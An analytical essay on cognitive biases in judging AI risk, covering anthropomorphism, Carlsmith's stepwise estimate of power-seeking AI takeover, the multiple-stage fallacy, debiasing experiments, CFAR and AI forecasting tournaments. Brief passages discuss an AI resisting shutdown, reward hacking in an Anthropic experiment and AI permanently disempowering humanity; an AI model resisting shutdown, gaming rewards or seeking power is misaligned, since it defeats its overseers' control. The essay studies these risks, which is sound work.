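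Yudkowsky also uses his own change of mind about AI as an example. In experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people who read about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power also came to think it less risky, although what they read had no bearing on the risks. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and felt no anxiety about it. But he writes that his worries changed after he worked through the problems in much greater detail, so the example supports studying AI at least as much as studying bias.

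Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) extend his list in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*. They note that the availability heuristic could skew judgment in either direction. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger, while someone who keeps seeing advertisements for safe products may underestimate it. They chose the biases because they seemed relevant to AI, and they propose experiments to test whether people show them in this setting, so their list is a set of hypotheses.

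Some people in the field thought training in rationality was worth funding. The Future of Life Institute's *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community* (2023) describes a grant of $111,757 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. CFAR planned to teach 45 promising AI students in 2016 and stay in contact with them afterward. The applicants, led by Anna Salamon, called familiarity with bias research and practice in overcoming biases "crucial to progress in the field".

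Their two reasons were that cognitive science had shown that even people with very high IQs have biases likely to affect their judgment of AI alignment, and that leaders of the field had found the training crucial. The abstract contains no data and cites no studies. The leaders' testimony is weak evidence because they can't see how they would have done without the training. Yudkowsky's chapter illustrates this problem with a recruiter who thinks highly of his own skill because many of the people he hired did well, but who never sees how the people he rejected would have done.

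### Imagining a human mind

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to things that aren't human. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, with emotions such as anger and fear.

People who think about AI can make the same mistake by asking what they would want in its place. One person might expect a very intelligent machine to resent taking orders, and another might expect it to be kind because wise people are kind. They make opposite predictions, but both assume the machine has motives that humans got from evolution and upbringing.

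In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky describes how some biologists once expected natural selection to favor animals that limited their own breeding when food was short, since this would be good for the group. In the 1970s Michael Wade created the conditions for such restraint to evolve by repeatedly breeding from the groups of flour beetles with the smallest populations. The beetles ate more of one another's eggs and larvae instead of limiting their breeding. Cannibalism reduces a population just as effectively as restraint does, but a kind person wouldn't think of it first.

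The example is also a warning about goals. A designer who asks for fewer customer complaints may imagine better service, but the easiest way to reduce complaints is to hide the complaint form. To notice this, the designer has to look for every way to satisfy the criterion, including things no decent employee would do.

However, calling a prediction anthropomorphic doesn't refute it. For example, one argument for expecting an AI system to resist being switched off is that it can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, once it is off. This argument doesn't assume that the system fears death as humans do. Whether a real system reasons this way depends on its training.

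Human comparisons also work better for language models than for an arbitrary machine, because the models learned from human writing. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiment, giving a model permission to cheat greatly reduced its other misbehavior, as it might with a child. A researcher who refused on principle to compare models with people could have missed that remedy. Knowing about anthropomorphism is a reason to ask whether a system has a given motive, but it doesn't settle the question. It is safer to ask what in the system's training would produce that motive, and then test for it.

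### Splitting an argument into steps

Many arguments about AI risk have several steps. If a disaster requires six things to happen, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the disaster is unlikely, with a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If there are instead three independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.3, disaster is likely, because the probability that at least one route leads to it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

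Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known estimate of the first kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered whether AI systems that plan, understand strategy and have advanced abilities would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the question into steps and gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

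| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
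| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The total is sensitive to small changes, since adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the original total to 12%. Reviewers who filled in their own numbers reached totals from far below 1% to above 75%, so working through the same steps showed them where they disagreed but didn't bring them to agreement.

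Critics say this kind of estimate is an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for getting a low probability by dividing an event into many stages. He thinks people who do this don't fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier stages had happened, hesitate to give any stage a probability near 1, and leave out other routes to the same result. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. A single case can't show that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who had survived four stages would surely have had a better than even chance at the fifth.

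A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of six steps looks 80% likely on its own, but each step after the first is 95% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all six happen is then 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.62. Multiplying the six separate figures would give about 0.26.

Yet in his 2008 chapter Yudkowsky warned of the opposite error. Seven independent events that each have a 90% chance will all happen only 48% of the time, and people tend to guess higher. Adding detail can also make a story seem more likely, as it did with Linda. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional analysts to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. The group whose question also included a Russian invasion of Poland gave the higher probability.

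Both warnings can be right. People who judge a detailed story as a whole may overestimate its probability, and people who multiply cautious estimates for its parts may underestimate it. The result also depends on how a researcher divides the problem. If safety requires six precautions to work, each with a probability of 0.8, then the probability of safety is 0.26 and the probability of disaster is 0.74. Yudkowsky makes this point about reassurances that a danger is under control "because of A, B, C, D, and E", when the failure of any one could be fatal.

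A researcher can check an estimate of the probability of disaster by breaking the question down twice, once into steps toward disaster and once into steps toward safety. The resulting probabilities of disaster and safety should add up to 1, and if they don't, at least one breakdown is wrong. This check requires only probability theory. Psychology helps predict the errors of people who skip it, but it can't show whether Carlsmith's 40% should have been 60%.

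### Whether training works

Telling people about a bias often does little to reduce it. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 24% found it negligent, compared with 57% of those who knew that the flood had happened. When people who knew about the flood were instructed to avoid hindsight bias, 56% still found the city negligent.

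Practice with feedback works better, though people can still be far too confident afterward. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers to factual questions. The answers should have fallen outside the ranges 2% of the time, but they did so 34% of the time. After the participants saw their scores and heard a long explanation, the rate dropped to 19%.

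More recent training has had larger effects. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments run for a US intelligence research agency, each on three biases. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The game prompted biased judgments, showed players how biased they had been and gave them practice problems. In all, 481 people completed the laboratory sessions, and most took another test online two or three months later.

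| Training | Fall in bias score immediately | Fall after two or three months |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

The game's effect was about 1.7 standard deviations immediately and 1.1 later in both experiments, which is large for an hour of training. But every participant received some training, so the experiments did not measure how much scores would have changed just from taking similar tests again.

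The game also reduced kinds of confirmation bias that it hadn't taught. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to interpret evidence in its favor. The game reduced the untaught kinds by 0.79 standard deviations immediately and 0.65 two months later. The training therefore transferred to new problems, though only to other problems on a bias test.

In both experiments, people who watched the video were better at recognizing and naming biases immediately afterward than people who played the game, but the players showed less bias overall. Naming a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, which is a reason to doubt training that consists mainly of reading lists of biases.

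Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game helped when nobody mentioned bias. Business students in Paris signed up to play it. In a separate class, they had to decide whether a racing team should race on a cold day, in a case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The payoffs favored racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine would almost certainly fail.

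Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the worse choice, to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. Sellier and colleagues describe the students who had played as 29% less likely to make that choice, but the difference is 13 points, or about 19%.

Students picked their own sessions instead of being assigned at random, so those who played early might already have been better at such problems, and they did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and the difference remained. It also appeared among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. These checks make the result more believable, but it is still one experiment, and PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* acknowledges that other researchers need to replicate it in other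 fields.

The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence, because its researchers did assign training at random and scored forecasts of real events. The project competed in a forecasting tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015. Participants learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of this training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years. The training covered several skills at once, so the researchers can't say how much of the gain came from the lessons on bias.

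CFAR's evidence about its own workshops is much weaker. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared the survey answers 135 participants gave shortly before a workshop with those they gave about a year after it. The surveys covered topics such as well-being and personality, and CFAR found changes in traits such as conscientiousness. This comparison can't separate the workshop's effects from those of anything else that happened that year, and the people who answered both surveys may have been those who liked the workshop most.

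In 2012 CFAR had also run a small trial in which it chose some participants at random. It interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and tried to score how well they reasoned, but the scores were unreliable, so it didn't repeat the interviews after the workshop. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the workshop improved reasoning about intellectual topics, the improvement that mattered most for the claim about AI alignment.

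### Knowledge of the subject

Training in general reasoning may matter less than knowing the subject. Morewedge and colleagues cite findings that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge, so their skill did not carry over to other subjects. Expertise doesn't protect people from every bias, though, since they also cite findings that doctors' choices of treatment change with how the options are worded, just as patients' do. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, found that political knowledge helped predict who did well in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, along with intelligence, open-mindedness and training.

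Yudkowsky largely accepts the point. He doubts that a scholar of bias who couldn't read physics equations could check the work of physicists who knew nothing about bias, and he wants one person to have both kinds of knowledge. He also writes that psychology can't settle how fast an AI system's intelligence would grow, because that is a technical question.

CFAR's critics raised a similar objection after it made AI safety its main purpose in late 2016. A commenter on Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016) asked why people who know a lot about AI should be badly lacking in rationality. Another commenter answered with a story about Daniel Kahneman, who had helped to discover the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Kahneman once led a team that was writing a textbook on judgment and expected to finish in about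 two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on as before, and the book took eight more years.

The story shows that expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee good judgment. It also counts against bias training, since few people have known more about bias than Kahneman. A third commenter replied that knowing about the fallacy could make someone less prone to it without making them immune, and the training experiments support this.

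### Bias as an accusation

People can also use their knowledge of bias to dismiss arguments they dislike. In experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, students spent more effort attacking political arguments they disagreed with than ones they agreed with, and this tendency was stronger among students who knew more about politics. Yudkowsky warns that teaching people about bias may give them "another opportunity to fail", because they now have one more fault to find in their opponents. He advises people to correct an opponent's factual errors before discussing the opponent's psychology, and asks why the psychology would matter if there are no errors.

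In the debate about CFAR's mission, one person suggested that AI researchers might dismiss safety concerns because they don't want to believe their work is dangerous. Another replied that safety researchers might exaggerate the concerns to avoid concluding that they work on a problem that doesn't exist. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

An organization that teaches reasoning and also has a view on AI has a related problem. Salamon wrote that CFAR would give participants the information they would want, even if it might lead them to conclusions CFAR thought wrong. A commenter doubted that good intentions would be enough. He expected staff who agreed about AI risk to discover and teach mainly the methods that support their view. He thought they would have no easy way to notice this, because AI risk has no measure comparable to average global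 temperature that outsiders can use to check progress.

Salamon later came to a partly similar view. She wrote that CFAR had treated rationality as an individual skill for most of its history, even though a large part of it is resisting group pressure. If she is right, the detective game and the calibration exercises leave out an important part of rationality, since people do both alone. A researcher could do well on a test of anchoring and still adopt the AI timeline that everyone at the office believes.

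### The forecasters' record on AI

Yudkowsky reports that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By 2008 he considered this forecast "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had gotten the numbers. Larger groups have since made forecasts that researchers can score.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to close the gap.

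Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included questions about the near future. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had the better record in general forecasting, but the experts came closer on this question.

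The institute's newer panel of experts may be making the same mistake. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding, since the AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But in another 2026 report, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

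### Bias or missing information

Errors that all fall in the same direction are statistically biased, but this doesn't show that a cognitive bias caused them. The forecasters may have lacked information. The 2022 tournament ended in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody outside the AI companies could know what they would build next.

Yudkowsky's chapter describes a nuclear test that shows the difference between poor calibration and missing technical knowledge. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15. Their arithmetic was right, but they had left out a reaction in one form of lithium. Training in calibration might have led them to give a wider range, but they could have learned about the reaction only by studying the physics.

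Several wrong forecasts about AI may also reflect one surprise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI progress will be unusually fast. Suppose also that fast progress would make her wrong on four benchmarks. If the misses were independent, each with a 10% chance, all four would happen only once in 10,000 times. Because they share a cause, all four will happen 10% of the time, even if her judgment is perfect. Counting each miss as separate evidence of bias would overstate the evidence that she is biased.

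Repeated errors are more informative. Forecasters who saw AI beat expectations after 2022 had a chance to correct themselves, so if their forecasts are still too low in 2026, they may be adjusting too little, as people often do when they start from an anchor. But progress may also have sped up again after they adjusted. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters, who are selected for good general judgment, did worse than experts on AI, which suggests that knowledge of AI matters. The experts' forecasts were also too low, so their knowledge was either incomplete or badly used.

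An experiment like the Good Judgment Project's could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give one group of forecasters an hour of training on bias, a second an hour's briefing on recent AI research, a third both and a fourth neither, then score their predictions about AI a year later. If the briefing helped and the training didn't, missing information would be the better explanation. If the training helped people who had also had the briefing, AI researchers would have a reason to take the training that doesn't depend on testimony.
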